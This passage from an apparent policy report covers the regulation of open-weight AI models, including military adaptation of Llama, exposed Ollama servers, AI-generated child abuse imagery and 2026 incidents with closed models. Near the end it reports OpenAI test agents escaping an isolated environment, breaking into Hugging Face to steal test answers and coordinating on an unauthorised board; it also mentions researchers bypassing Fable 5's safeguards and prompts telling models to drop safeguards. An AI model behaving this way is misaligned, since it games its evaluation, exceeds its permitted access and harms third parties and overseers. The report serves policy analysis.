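The comparison between published code and model weights is good for copies that already exist. PGP, the DVD program and the Tornado Cash code all stayed in circulation, as published weights do. Model files are far larger than PGP was, but that only slows copying.

The comparison is much weaker for future releases. The ideas behind encryption were in textbooks, and a competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description in a few days, which is how so many foreign companies came to offer such products. Training a model near the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money, and only a few companies do it. A government with authority over one of them can stop its next release before anyone has a copy, which no government could do with encryption.

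This advantage is limited because developers in other countries can keep publishing and because reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. Distillation and further training of existing weights let smaller groups catch up without paying to train a model from scratch. A release restriction might therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a year or two.

Such a delay is more useful with models than it was with encryption. Strong encryption stays effective, and a version of PGP from the 1990s could still protect a message well if its user had chosen a long enough key. But a model becomes less useful for hacking as defenders repair the flaws it could exploit.

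The largest open-weight models also need more computing power than PGP, which ran on any home computer, so most of their users rely on companies to host them. Companies obeyed the export rules of the 1990s and the 2022 sanctions on Tornado Cash even while individuals ignored both, so hosts would probably comply with a legal duty too.

The balance of benefits and harms was also unusually clear for encryption. Banks, shops and hospitals needed strong encryption to work online, and the products that hid criminals' messages also protected everyone else's. The balance for open-weight models is still disputed. An American president who wanted to restrict the next release after a disaster would have a better practical case than Gregg had in 2001, but would probably face the same kind of opposition from companies that depend on the technology.

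## Llama and the hostile use of American open-weight models

The open-weight models linked to the attacks of 2026 were Chinese, and American officials mostly proposed keeping Chinese models off American systems. In November 2024, by contrast, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built an intelligence tool on Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. Congress has authority over Meta that it lacks over DeepSeek, so it could have restricted Meta's next release. Instead, federal policy became friendlier to American open-weight models over the following year. Nobody has shown that the tool harmed anyone, so this case is a much weaker test than a disaster would be.

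### ChatBIT

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a June paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which belong to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers built a tool called ChatBIT by further training a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to process intelligence and answer military questions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

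They tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, another derivative of Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT scored higher on two measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. It also correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. This suggests that the extra training taught the model some military subject matter, but a good description of an American laboratory falls far short of useful intelligence.

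A Tom's Hardware headline mistakenly credited ChatBIT with around 90 percent of GPT-4's performance, a figure claimed for Vicuna, the model that ChatBIT beat. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not specify whether the PLA had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because adapting a model takes far less data than training one from scratch, which is a large part of the appeal of open weights.

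It is also unclear which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang named Llama 2 but gave its release date as February 2023, when the first Llama came out. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes a version of their story that mentions only "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung describes a model introduced in February 2023 and trained on one trillion tokens, which also fits the first Llama better.

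Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers, but the full model appeared online within days. Senator Josh Hawley's office announced in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) that he and Senator Richard Blumenthal had written to Meta about the leak. If ChatBIT's makers started from the first Llama, they may have benefited from a failed attempt to restrict access rather than from a decision to publish. But Meta openly released Llama 2 five months after the first Llama, so they could soon have had a better model without any leak.

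Other Chinese institutions experimented with Llama. Cheung reports that researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a defence conglomerate, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In their simulation, it improved the jamming strategy's scores by about 25 to 31 percent. A police force in Zhejiang province studied using Llama to summarise reports and decide which incidents to handle first.

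### Meta's reply and the reaction in Congress

Meta's terms forbade military use and espionage, and Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized". The company also dismissed the model as outdated. Cheung calls such licence terms "paper tigers", and Meta could do little to enforce them because it had no account to close and little hope of winning a lawsuit against a Chinese military academy.

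Days later, Meta announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Fortune (2024) called the timing slightly awkward, because American contractors now had permission to do roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without it. A programme with so many partners takes more than a few days to arrange, so the news about ChatBIT probably did not prompt it, though the news did not lead Meta to postpone it either.

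Meta then extended the offer to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*).

In Congress, the main public reaction came from John Moolenaar, the chairman who later wrote the House report on Chinese models. In *Moolenaar* (2024), a statement published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, he accused the Chinese Communist Party of "weaponizing our open-access technology" and called for a "critical reassessment" of how the United States protects its lead. He did not propose a measure, although he had co-sponsored a suitable bill six months earlier.

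By November 2026 he was recommending a national initiative to build more American open-weight models. Hawley also responded differently depending on where a model came from. He sent Meta questions about its leak, but answered DeepSeek's success with a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI. However, the bill would also have banned exports, and a court might have applied that ban to an American company that published weights on a website open to Chinese users.

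Nationality only partly explains the muted reaction. ChatBIT also had no identifiable victims, and the main evidence that it worked was its makers' own paper. Even outside the United States, the issue drew little official interest. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, argues that global forums on AI governance had paid too little attention to military uses of open models.

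### From the ENFORCE Act to the AI Action Plan

The bill Moolenaar had co-sponsored was the *ENFORCE Act* (2024), which Representative Michael McCaul introduced in May 2024. It would have let the president require a licence to export AI systems that pose a serious risk to national security. McCaul told his colleagues that it would allow controls on closed systems without affecting open-source models, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 3 (*Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024).

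The text did not contain that assurance. It covered model weights, and it applied to any system that someone "could foreseeably" modify to make it dangerous, even if the developer had added safeguards. That description fits the usual worry about open weights better than the one about closed weights. The president could also have required licences for items that export law did not otherwise control, which might have included published files. McCaul's promise therefore depended on how later officials used the power.

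The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties organisation, and three other groups warned in a letter that the bill could in effect ban online publication of AI systems. They doubted that the existing exemption for published software would be enough, because many developers who call their models open still restrict their use, as Meta did with Llama. They asked Congress to make clear that the exemption included such models. The bill lapsed without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

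While the bill was pending, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, considered whether to restrict powerful open-weight models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had mentioned the risk that people would remove a model's safeguards. The agency weighed three options: restricting the weights, monitoring the risks and preparing to respond, or accepting and promoting openness. In July 2024, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring and advised against restricting the weights of currently available systems. In the full report, the agency advised against restrictions "at this time", leaving room for a different answer if the evidence changed.

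The ChatBIT report could have provided such evidence, but the Commerce Department's next major rule exempted published weights for models of any size. The rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was issued in January 2025 and mainly limited exports of advanced chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold that China's ministries later put in their own draft. It exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since controlling them would achieve little if foreigners could download something better.

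A closed American model therefore faced stricter export rules than an open one with the same abilities. This makes sense if the aim is to stop a rival from getting weights it cannot already download, but it is an odd safeguard against misuse, because a company could escape the control by publishing its model. The department had judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being.

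The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, days before companies would have had to comply. It called the rule burdensome and objected that it treated many friendly countries as second-tier. The withdrawal did not affect Meta's published models, which the rule had never covered. In July, the White House promised in its AI Action Plan to support American open models, which it thought could become global standards. It left developers to choose between open and closed release.

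The American models that the United States restricted in June 2026 were closed models, which Anthropic had to disable. CyberScoop reports that a group of senators later complained that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List had nearly doubled while the controls were in force. This is weak evidence that the controls caused the gain, since shares can rise for many reasons, but the complaint shows that the senators were quick to connect a limit on an American model with a benefit to China. The White House's voluntary framework of August left open models alone.

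### Exposed copies of Llama and Gemma

ChatBIT became known because its makers wrote about it. Most private copies of a model leave no such trace, but researchers can count the ones that owners leave reachable from the internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, did this with Censys, a company that maps the internet. In January 2026 they published *Silent Brothers*, a study of computers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware.

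Over 293 days of scanning, they found 175,108 exposed computers in 130 countries. They recorded which models each computer offered and, where they could, the system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. More than a third of the computers appeared only once. About 23,000 stayed online long enough to account for most of the activity. Llama was the most common model family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2.

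The researchers could read the system prompts of only about a quarter of the models they observed. Of that quarter, 7.5 percent could potentially enable harmful activity, according to Reuters' story on the study, as carried by Newsmax. That is just under 2 percent of all the models observed, though the true share could be higher because nobody knows what the hidden prompts contain. The study identified potentially harmful prompts but did not count attacks. At least 201 of the exposed computers used standard prompts that told the model to drop its safeguards.

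Strangers can also misuse a model whose owner has done nothing wrong. A spammer who finds an exposed computer can use its model to write phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the exposed computers also advertised models that could operate other software, so an intruder might do more than produce text. The simplest remedy is for owners to control who can reach their machines, as they would with any other server. This defender duty would work equally well for American and Chinese models.

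More than 40,000 of the computers offered both Llama and Qwen2. If the Chinese model were banned, a criminal could still use the American one on the same machine. Switching would probably make little difference for spam and phishing, since neither needs a model near the frontier. Most of the exposed models were small enough to run on ordinary hardware, so the study is poor evidence about the danger of releasing a model as capable as GLM-5.3.

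Reuters collected responses from companies and a policy researcher, but not from governments. Meta would not discuss developers' responsibility for later abuse, but pointed to the protection tools it offers people who build on Llama. Microsoft said it tests its models before release for the risks of exposed, self-hosted use. Rachel Adams, head of the Global Center on AI Governance, argued that laboratories can't be responsible for every misuse but have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harm and provide tools to reduce it. Legislators could make that duty a legal obligation for frontier developers without banning open release.

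### Muse Glimmer

Earlier in 2026 Meta stopped publishing its best model and kept the weights of Muse Spark private, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark too. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay the same day supporting American open-source AI, and criticised American restrictions that benefit foreign laboratories.

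Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. Meta compressed it to fit in less than 20 gigabytes of memory, so it runs on a personal computer with one graphics card (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). A duty on hosts would not apply to people who run it this way. But a model of this size is likely to be much less capable than the largest ones. Meta made it by distilling the larger Muse (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026), so it could publish some of Muse's ability while keeping the original to itself.

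Meta also gave up the restrictions in Llama's licence. Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no ban on military use, so PLA researchers who built a new ChatBIT on it would not breach Meta's terms. The old ban had not stopped them, so losing it makes little practical difference. The new licence also avoids the problem the ACLU raised, because a model that anyone may redistribute freely fits the exemption for published software.

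eWeek links the release to growing pressure from Chinese open-weight models. If that is right, competition with Chinese companies affected Meta's decisions more than misuse by Chinese researchers did. The news about ChatBIT had not stopped Meta from widening access to Llama, while the success of its Chinese rivals helped persuade it to publish again.

### Which arguments would survive an attack

People defend American open models on three main grounds: competition with China, the needs of domestic industry, and use by allies. A serious attack would affect each argument differently.

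Clegg's case for competition was that the world will settle on some open standard for AI whether or not the United States takes part, so the standard should be American. An attack with an American model would not change that. Meta's supporters could add that the attackers would otherwise have used a Chinese model, but this reply is convincing only if China publishes models at least as capable. Publishing models to compete with China also gives them to China, as ChatBIT showed. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar", because its best scientists collaborate so much with America's best. But such collaboration does not by itself give China the weights of an unpublished model.

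The argument from domestic industry would probably still hold for ordinary models, because startups would need cheap models they can adapt and a general ban would hurt them. But many startups could manage with models well below the frontier, so Congress could restrict only the most dangerous releases without hurting much of the industry. Companies that want the strongest models for programming would lose more, and they would have to explain why their savings justified the risk.

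An attack would weaken the case for allied use more than the other two, because that case never depended on publication. Kaplan mainly argues that governments can run Llama on their own secure computers and train it on secret data. A defence ministry could do the same if Meta delivered the weights privately. Public release is simpler and spares allies from asking permission, but those advantages are small compared with a disaster. They would look even smaller if the victim were an ally such as South Korea, which Meta lists among the countries it is helping to defend.

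All three arguments have also benefited from the lack of proof that open weights add much danger. NTIA's advice was explicitly provisional, and the ACLU objected that the evidence for added risk from AI was only speculative. An attack would directly undermine that position if investigators could tie it to downloaded American weights and showed that the attackers had no good substitute. The most likely restriction would then be a limit on capability, which might stop Meta from releasing Muse Spark's weights but not affect Muse Glimmer. Meta had made a similar distinction when it initially kept Muse Spark's weights private.

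## Open image generators and child sexual abuse material

Since 2023, child-protection organisations have documented offenders using open-weight image models to make sexual abuse material of children, so the ACLU's 2024 objection that the evidence of added risk from AI was speculative does not apply to image generators. The organisations also report that these offenders choose open-weight models because no company can see what they do with them. Even so, most of the main new laws in Britain, the United States and the European Union punish offenders or target the specialised tools that offenders make, and none of them bans open image models in general.

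### The counts, and the preference for open models

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that has legal permission to view and assess child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed from the internet. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the charity reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025. The total included 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. About 65 percent of the videos were in the most severe category in British law, compared with 43 percent of the criminal videos that did not involve AI. Girls appeared in 97 percent of the images.

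Analysts found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 images in those six months, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. These figures cover only still images.

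These counts are a poor measure of how fast the problem is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14 percent rise in all AI material in 2025. Since videos rose by more than 3,400, still images must have fallen that year, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, before rising again in 2026. A real fall that large seems unlikely. The foundation cautions in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also cannot see material that offenders keep on their own devices or exchange through encrypted services, so the true totals are certainly higher.

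The Internet Watch Foundation calls open models "the tool of choice for offenders" because they run on private computers without moderation. Some offender forums advise against hosted services, and a few ban members who try to use them, because a company could keep records and identify the user. In one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models that people had adapted to generate child sexual abuse material.

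This is better evidence that openness matters than anything from the Korean banks or the ConnectWise attack. It comes from the offenders' own discussions and describes a preference that restricting release would have frustrated, at least for a time. But these offenders belong to communities that are unusually careful about anonymity. Other people make abuse material with hosted apps and chatbots, so some of this harm would have occurred even without open image models.

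### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, was among the first powerful image generators that anyone could download. Its developers trained it on pictures from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. The German non-profit LAION compiled the list with funding from Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, according to 404 Media.

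In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). He had found known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the number as at least 1,008, or about one link in five million. Although the proportion is tiny, developers had used records of those children's abuse to build a commercial product.

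Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford group asked everyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete that set or have it cleaned. Google had already decided in 2022 not to release its Imagen model, which was built on a LAION dataset, after an audit of the dataset found pornography and racist slurs.

LAION took its datasets offline after the study. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after using lists from the Internet Watch Foundation and other child-protection groups to remove 2,236 links. Thiel had told 404 Media that anyone who downloaded the full original would have abuse material "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". The new version did not change those copies or the models that developers had already trained.

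One of those models was Stable Diffusion 1.5, published by the American company Runway. Runway removed the weights from Hugging Face in the same month, saying it was retiring old research models. By then the model had been available for almost two years, and other users put copies back on the site. As with the withdrawal of ARTEX, the model remained available after an official source was removed.

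Removing abuse images from the training data is a sensible duty for the maker of a general model, because it spares victims from having their images used again. But it is only a partial safeguard, since offenders also adapt finished models themselves, and no choice of training data can stop them once they have the weights.

### Whom the laws bind

The British Parliament extended its ban on indecent photographs of children to realistic computer-made images in 1994, as Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains. But it had not banned models specialised to produce such images. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes offenders selling these models to each other for significant profits. One anonymous webpage linked to models made in the likeness of 128 named victims.

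Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes this gap for England and Wales, and parallel provisions cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. Under Section 72, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a tool for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The tool can be a program, a file or a service. A company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. A model library must therefore remove specialised versions when it learns of them, a duty much like the one discussed above for altered copies of GLM-5.3.

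The British offence is not meant to apply to developers of general models, and the Home Office states that it "will not criminalise AI developers". McCaul made a similar promise about open-source models and the ENFORCE Act, but the wording of his bill did not support it. The British wording mostly supports the Home Office's statement, because it covers things "made or adapted for use" in creating abuse images, and a general image model is made for other purposes. A developer who knowingly tuned a model for this abuse would still be guilty.

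Ministers announced the offence in February 2025, but on 25 August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it as prospective, meaning not yet in force. Under section 255, the offence starts only when the government makes a separate order.

The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to test whether models can produce abuse images. Without that permission, a child-protection group that ran such a test might itself break the law. Such testing could later support a duty on developers, but the power does not by itself require them to submit their models.

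American federal law targets people and platforms. Prosecutors can charge someone who makes AI abuse images under the child pornography laws if a real child is recognisable, and otherwise under obscenity law. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, no federal law specifically criminalises the tools specialised for making these images. The Constitution also limits how far Congress can go. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appear to show a child, and a district court has more recently held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated ones, though this protection does not extend to producing them.

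The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI forgeries, and adds separate rules for images of minors. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The STOP CSAM Act, a bill that senators reintroduced in 2025, would expand the liability of companies that host or promote abuse material. Neither measure imposes duties on the developers of image models.

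One of the European Union's two measures is a ban in the AI Act, its general law on AI, which covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery and applies from 2 December 2026. The Act's bans generally bind companies that put an AI system on the European market and organisations that use one, but not private individuals at home. They also apply to free and open-source systems, which the Act exempts from many of its other rules. The ban therefore clearly covers a tool sold for this abuse. It might also affect general image generators, depending on what regulators expect of developers whose systems can produce these images but were not designed to. If regulators expect effective safeguards, a hosted service can comply much more easily than a developer who publishes weights.

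The EU institutions have also reached political agreement on a revised directive on child sexual abuse. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive*, every member state will have to criminalise designing, adapting, distributing or supplying AI systems "built specifically" for this abuse, as well as possessing the images. This is close to the British offence and fills the gap that the AI Act leaves for private offenders.

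| Measure | User | Specialised tool | Platform | Maker of a general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence, awaiting a start date in August 2026 | Yes, for making or possessing the tool | Yes | Only if it knows of the tool and leaves it up | No, unless it builds or adapts a model for abuse |
| US criminal law on the images | Yes | No specific offence | Must report abuse material it knows of | No |
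| US Take It Down Act | Yes, for publishing | No | Yes, must remove images on request | No |
| EU ban in the AI Act, from 2 December 2026 | Organisations, not private individuals | Yes | If it supplies or operates the system | Possibly |
| EU directive, politically agreed | Yes | Yes | Depends on national law | No |

A developer's nationality seems to have had little influence on these choices. Stability AI is British, so the UK government had the same authority over a leading developer that the US government had over Meta, yet it aimed its new offence at people who adapt models rather than at developers.

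### Why general image models stayed legal

Open image models have many lawful users, including artists, designers, game studios and researchers. The Internet Watch Foundation, the leading British charity working against online child sexual abuse material, acknowledges that open-source technology supports legitimate research and innovation. It asks for safer design and testing before release, and its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, has called for binding legislation that would require companies to develop safer models. A government ban on open image models would have gone further than the charity's requests.

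Existing criminal law also weakened the case for a ban. Making and possessing the images was already a crime in Britain, so ministers could present the problem as a loophole that a short amendment would close. Existing law was a weaker argument against a ban in the United States, where it covers wholly synthetic images less consistently. The First Amendment makes a ban on general models even harder there, because most of what people do with an image generator is lawful expression.

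The most important factor was probably that legislators had a narrow target. A model specialised for producing child sexual abuse material has no lawful use outside testing and law enforcement, so a ban doesn't affect honest users, and hardly anyone will defend the model in public. Legislators could therefore act firmly without arguing about open weights at all. The drawback is that the police have to find the tool, often on a private computer, and the general model remains available for an offender to make another.

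The harm also reaches one child at a time, in many countries, and for some victims it never ends. A survivor whom the Internet Watch Foundation calls Olivia is now in her twenties, and offenders have made models from the images of her abuse. Unlike the events Birkland studied, this harm has come to public notice mostly through annual reports, and journalists cannot lawfully show the evidence. The public is not indifferent, since 82 percent of British adults in a poll the foundation published in March 2026 wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. However, it is easier to agree with that statement than to support a ban on open models, and a poll does not give Parliament a deadline to act.

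Two scandals that were more concentrated in time suggest that timing does matter. In 2024, networks on the messaging service Telegram circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 South Korean schools and universities, and from the military. The government made it a crime to possess or view such images and raised the sentence for making them to seven years. The response was quick, but it restricted users. More than 80 percent of those the police arrested were teenagers, so it is doubtful that a longer sentence was the best remedy.

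The other scandal concerned xAI's hosted chatbot, Grok. Around the start of 2026, people used it to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children, many of which appeared on the social network X. The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes* reports that within weeks the British government brought into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had passed in 2025, and promoted a ban on "nudification" tools that was already in preparation. Ofcom, the media regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of X's global revenue.

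Both measures predate the scandal, as Kingdon would expect, but the government also went further. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) reports that the original proposals made individuals criminally responsible and did not regulate the models, and that on 16 February ministers announced they would make chatbot providers responsible for illegal content too. A few weeks of visible abuse on one hosted service, Grok, led to a planned duty on AI companies, which three years of reports about open models had not done in Britain, partly because Grok had an owner who could change it.

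### How a mass-casualty attack would compare

Open models would still have lawful uses after an attack that killed many people, but those uses would protect open release less than they did for image generators. An image model can produce abuse material without being near the frontier, so no limit on capability would have removed the danger while sparing ordinary users. Such a limit would be possible if the attack depended on a model's advanced hacking or biological ability.

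Murder, terrorism and computer intrusion are already crimes, so the argument from existing law would technically apply to a disaster, but it would persuade few people. The threat of prison does not deter attackers who expect to die or who live where the courts cannot reach them, and after mass deaths voters would ask how to prevent the next attack. Prevention is just as urgent for a child whose abuser uses these models, but politicians have found it easier to treat that abuse as a matter for the police.

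An attack would differ most in timing and visibility. It would have a date, a place and identified victims, and the news would cover it for weeks. If investigators named an open-weight model early enough, legislators would face the kind of pressure that Grok produced, but over far greater harm. They could not repeat the solution they used for Grok, because no company could switch the model off, and this could make restricting future releases more attractive.

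If the attackers had used a model altered to help with attacks, Parliament would have a narrow target. It could copy the British offence and punish those who make or supply such models. The new offence would be harder to draft than the original, because security researchers need tools that can attack systems, while nobody outside testing and law enforcement needs a generator of child abuse images. An exemption for defenders would have to be wide, and attackers would claim it. If the attackers had used an unmodified general model, an offence aimed at specialised tools would not cover it, and legislators would have to choose between regulating general models and leaving the law on AI as it was.

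## Incidents with closed models in 2026 and the rules for all frontier developers

In the summer of 2026, American officials had to decide how to handle closed general-purpose models from American companies. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models because of what they might do. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and members of Congress responded by writing letters and proposing rules for all frontier developers.

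### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the letter that led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Its licence requirement covered only foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it did not order the company to cut off Americans.

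The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. At a July hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". The departments that normally help review export licences did not review this order, and Kessler said they did not have to.

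Anthropic considered the finding minor. It gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's series of open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it raises a fair question, which four members of the House had already put to Lutnick on 18 June. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) asks whether unrestricted open-weight models had a similar capability, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. If Anthropic was right, the order took the ability away from one company's customers while anyone could still download a model with the same ability from another company.

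The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and on a regulation meant to stop exports to foreign military intelligence services. Both apply to exports, so the department had to treat a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. Mayer Brown points out that the department had taken the opposite position on cloud software in three advisory opinions to industry between 2009 and 2014, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

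The department would have had a better argument for restricting the transfer of weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reasons that someone who receives a model's weights probably receives controlled technology, whereas someone who sends the model a question receives only the answer. But the exemption for published material, discussed above for encryption, would protect weights that a developer had posted for everyone. So the department stretched its powers to restrict a hosted model, but the existing rules might have given it no power over an equally capable open one.

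The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on Fable four days later. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked harmless requests more often.

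Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models, faster warnings about failed safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments are voluntary, as is the early-access framework in President Trump's executive order of 2 June, under which developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

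After the Fable order, this cooperation does not seem entirely voluntary. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That threat is credible against a company that hosts its model and can switch it off, but much less so against a developer in Beijing or one that has already published its weights.

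### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its servers. It did not know who was responsible, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the agents had run on a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight model. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had run on its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure how well they could do them.

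OpenAI was running the test in an isolated environment, but the models found a previously unknown software flaw there and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to get them. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research institute METR counted about 700 agents in the attack over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

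Between 16 and 21 July, an observer could reasonably have blamed an open-weight model for the attack, because the agents moved at great speed, followed no usage policy and had no obvious owner. If Congress had been ready to vote on a ban on open release that week, supporters could have mistakenly cited the attack as a reason to pass it.

The attack also shows that keeping weights private lets a developer stop a model only once it notices a problem. OpenAI could stop its models, and it later deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. But according to a letter from members of Congress, OpenAI did not know for roughly a week that its models had hacked Hugging Face. A rule against publishing weights would have made no difference, but a duty to contain and monitor models during testing might have prevented the attack.

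The open-weight model in this incident, GLM-5.2, helped the victim, Hugging Face, investigate after hosted models had blocked the work. Because Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, neither the attackers' data nor the credentials they had stolen left the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable self-hosted model ready before an incident, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

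Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further and wrote that all defenders needed more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird whom CNA quotes, was more cautious. He wanted American companies to keep their safeguards but give approved users more access. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access by adding it to a programme for trusted defenders.

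That is a reasonable substitute for open weights if a defender has joined the programme in advance. Hugging Face joined only after the attack, and OpenAI had a particular reason to admit it quickly. A small hospital with an intruder on its network might have to wait for approval, but it could download an open-weight model at once if it had the hardware and someone who knew how to use it. A government that restricted open releases would therefore need to give defenders a fast way to get help from closed models.

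### What Washington did, and what it had already planned

Few of the measures that applied to closed models in 2026 were binding, and several predated the attack.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status | Relation to the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on early access | 2 June | Voluntary for developers | Came before it |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Binding, but lifted by 30 June | Came before it |
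| Illinois SB 315 | Signed before the attack | Law | Came before it |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Bill | Introduced after it, but drafted before |
| Letter led by Representative Beyer | 15 September | Request | Cites it |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary | Followed several incidents |
| SAFE AI Act | November | Outline of a bill | Followed several incidents |

Illinois' SB 315, a safety law for frontier models from the same summer, was signed before OpenAI's models attacked anyone, so it was not a response to those attacks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions that legislators had already passed it by the time the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, came out on 4 June.

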